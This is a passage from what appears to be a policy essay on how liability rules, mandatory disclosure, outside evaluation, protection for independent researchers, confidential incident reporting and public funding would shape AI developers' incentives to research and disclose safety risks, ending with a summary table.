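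Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society when companies are not liable or when negligence applies. Under strict liability, the choice makes no difference in their model, because customers expect full compensation and so do not care how dangerous the product is. The choice could matter, however, if victims need the company's data to prove causation. Mandatory disclosure could help them recover damages, but it would also give the company another reason not to test.

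The problem would disappear if the law could require the right tests as well as disclosure of the results. Regulators rarely know enough to specify all the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Similarly, an AI developer required to run a fixed list of tests could pass all of them without learning about a new danger.

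Outside evaluators can look beyond such a list if they are free to choose their own questions. They now depend on developers for access, which Ramakrishnan thinks gives them strong reasons not to offend the companies. He argues that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and should give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they do it well. The EU's AI Act already requires evaluations of the most capable models, but that requirement does not by itself give outsiders this power.

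Outside evaluation would improve disclosure only if evaluators had a right to publish their conclusions. Developers could be allowed to remove trade secrets or details that would help attackers, and a regulator could review those removals so that developers could not hide an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. Developers would not have to follow the evaluators' recommendations, but a published warning would make it harder for them to argue later that nobody had foreseen the harm.

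### Protection for independent researchers

Researchers who study a model without the developer's invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued. A law could protect those who test in good faith, avoid harming users and report dangerous faults privately before publishing them. It would need clear conditions, since a criminal caught attacking a system could also claim to be doing research.

This protection would also give developers more reason to do their own hazard research. If independent studies of the untested product raised victims' chance of proving causation from 10 to 70 percent, a strictly liable company would expect to pay $70 million without its own test and $60 million with it, so skipping the test would no longer save it money.

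Testers might also need protection from lawsuits by people whom a model later injures. Ramakrishnan suggests that nonprofit safety testers should perhaps have complete immunity. He would not extend this to a company that a developer pays to test a model if the company is grossly careless, since immunity would give it less reason to test well.

None of these protections would help outsiders study unreleased models or a developer's usage records. For that research, they would still need a legal right of access.

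### Confidential incident reports

A developer may learn of a dangerous fault when an agent does something alarming but harms nobody. If the developer reports the incident publicly, rivals can avoid the same mistake, but a plaintiff in a later case can cite the report to prove that the danger was foreseeable. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. They would make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents.

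Confidentiality encourages reporting but can deprive victims of evidence. It can also leave the developer with too little reason to fix the fault, as in the earlier example of a company that tested its product under a complete privilege. The conflict with victims' interests is small for near misses, because no one needs the report to recover damages. Once someone has been hurt, secrecy protects the developer by keeping evidence from the victim.

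A law could therefore keep reports of near misses confidential and require disclosure when people suffer serious harm. It could also protect the report but not the underlying records, so that a developer could not hide a log from a court by attaching it to a report. The hardest cases would be incidents where nobody knows yet whether anyone was hurt. A developer that noticed its chatbot making some users more isolated might call this a near miss, and the users might never find out. An independent body could classify such incidents and review its decision when new evidence appeared.

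Experience with cybersecurity suggests that voluntary reporting is not enough. Companies kept most attacks quiet because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the country would know much more about which defences work if such reporting had begun 20 years earlier.

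### Public funding

Governments can pay for safety research directly. The case for this is strongest for tools that anyone can copy, because a developer that invents one cannot capture its full value. The choice of recipient matters, because a company would not look for a technique that would raise its required spending, even if a subsidy covered the whole cost of the research. A university laboratory has no such reason to avoid the discovery, and if its grant requires publication, a developer cannot suppress the result.

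Trout suggests that governments could charge developers premiums for covering disasters too large for private insurers, and spend the proceeds on safety. The premiums would also discourage risk if developers paid less as they became safer.

Officials may spend public research money on the wrong projects. A developer that expected a successful safeguard to increase its costs would also have a reason not to let outsiders test it on a closed model, so public funding would achieve more if it came with secure access to developers' models and data. Whether developers adopted the safeguards would still depend on courts, regulators and customers.

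The table shows how each remedy would probably change developers' decisions compared with an ordinary negligence rule. For public funding and protection of independent researchers, it also includes research by outsiders.

| Remedy | Funding research | Disclosing results | Adopting safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | More, if victims can prove causation | Less, if victims need the developer's evidence | More |
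| Manufacturer residual liability | More, but little on misuse | Less, if victims need the developer's evidence | More, but little on misuse |
| Extra damages for not investigating or hiring evaluators | More on hazards | More | Little direct effect |
| Extra damages for omitting a rival's safeguard | Uncertain | Uncertain | More, once one developer uses it |
| Shared residual liability | More on tools that rivals can use | More among developers | More, through pressure from rivals |
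| Liability insurance | More, with a mutual or single insurer | More to insurers, perhaps less to courts | More, if premiums reflect safeguards |
| Mandatory disclosure alone | Less on hazards | More | More, if customers or courts respond |
| Mandatory outside evaluation | More on hazards | More, if evaluators can publish | Some, through published warnings |
| Protection for independent researchers | More on released models | More | Some, through published findings |
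| Confidential incident reporting | Some, through shared lessons | More to other developers, less to victims | Uncertain |
| Public funding | More | More, if grants require publication | Little without other rules |
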